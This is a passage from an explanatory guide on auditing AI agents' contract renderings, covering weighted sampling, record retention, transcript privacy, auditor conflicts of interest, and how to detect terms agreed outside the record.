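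The auditor could instead check all 100 large contracts and a random 299 of the other 9,900. Suppose this turns up five errors in the first group and three in the second. Dividing eight errors by 399 cases gives 2.0%, but that overstates the overall rate because the sample contains too many large contracts. Each error has to count for the number of agreements it represents:

```
(5 + 3 × 9,900 / 299) / 10,000 = 1.04%
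```

Unusual contracts also deserve extra attention, even when they are small, because they are more likely to contain a clause that no template covers, and readers are less able to guess what a summary leaves out. Auditors could draw an extra sample of contracts with hand-written clauses, very long transcripts or a recently changed mandate.

When renderings are made from templates, a mistake in a template sentence recurs in every rendering that uses it, so the auditor should read each new version of the template in full and run scenarios on it before release. The auditor can then use sampling mainly to check whether the software picked the right template and values.

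### What to keep

An auditor can't check what nobody saved. For each agreement, the company needs to keep the following:

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Agreement record, with any later versions | the standard for every check |
| Exact text shown, including its language and layout | what the principal could have read |
| Version of the templates and rendering software, or the model, its instructions and settings | tracing an error to its cause and finding other agreements it affected |
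| Approval, with its time and signature | who accepted which version |
| Transcript | terms that never reached the record |
| Mandate, with the time of each change | whether the agent had authority |

Storing only a hash of the displayed text isn't enough, because a hash can confirm a copy but can't recreate the text if it's lost. Rerunning the old software may not recreate it either, since a language model can produce different words from the same input.

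*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can settle a question of fact only if it identifies events in legally relevant terms and records how they are related. An entry such as "message sent, 10:14" doesn't show whether the bakery's agent had authority to accept a renewal. The log has to identify the message as an acceptance, link it to a particular offer, and link both to the mandate in force at 10:14. The paper presents this as a minimum requirement, and a log that meets it can still be false.

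The company should keep these records for as long as someone could bring a claim. In most of the United States, the usual limit for claims over sales of goods is four years from the breach, so a dispute about the bakery's purchases in December 2028 could begin as late as December 2032. The bakery should hold its own copies because it may want to sue the agent's provider.

### Who may see the records, and who pays

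Transcripts can contain price limits, customers' names and other information that neither company wants outsiders to read. Most checks need only the record and the rendering, so the auditor can start with those. The auditor would then need only a smaller sample of transcripts to look for missing terms, plus the transcript of any agreement that raised a serious alarm. Software should compare the parties' names before anyone removes them for privacy.

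The bakery's transcript also contains the mill's messages, so the two companies should agree in the contract on access to the transcript. The auditor must also not reveal the bakery's private instructions to the mill. Sending a contract to an outside company's language model discloses the contract to that company, so an auditor with sensitive files may have to run a model on its own computers and accept lower accuracy.

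If the agent's provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because it may not get the next contract if it finds many errors. A bakery can't afford its own audit, but a trade association could pay for one for all its members. Providers could also pay into a common fund, with someone else assigning the auditors.

Whoever pays for the audit, a third party should choose the sample and supply the seeded errors. Otherwise an auditor could pick easy cases and report a misleadingly high catch rate. The published result should include the number of agreements checked, how they were chosen, the catch rate for each kind of error, and every material error found. These arrangements are also proposals, and there is no field evidence that they would work for renderings of agents' contracts.

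### Terms agreed outside the record

Every check so far compares the rendering with the record, so none would reveal that the mill's agent had promised Tuesday deliveries in a message but the promise was missing from the record. The auditor can find such omissions by having a model list every commitment in the transcript and look for each one in the record. People should review the unmatched commitments, because many will be offers that the other side rejected or that a later message replaced.

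A transcript covers only recorded channels. Two managers may settle a discount by phone, or the agents may continue in an email thread that the platform doesn't store. The auditor can therefore ask each principal separately, in writing, whether any other terms exist.

Another test is to compare the record with invoices, deliveries and payments. Suppose the record sets the price at $0.90 and the mill bills $0.87 every month. Either the invoicing software has an error, or the parties have agreed to a discount that isn't in the record. If they agreed to a discount, the bakery's owner should have the lower price recorded, because the mill could otherwise stop the discount and try to claim back the difference.
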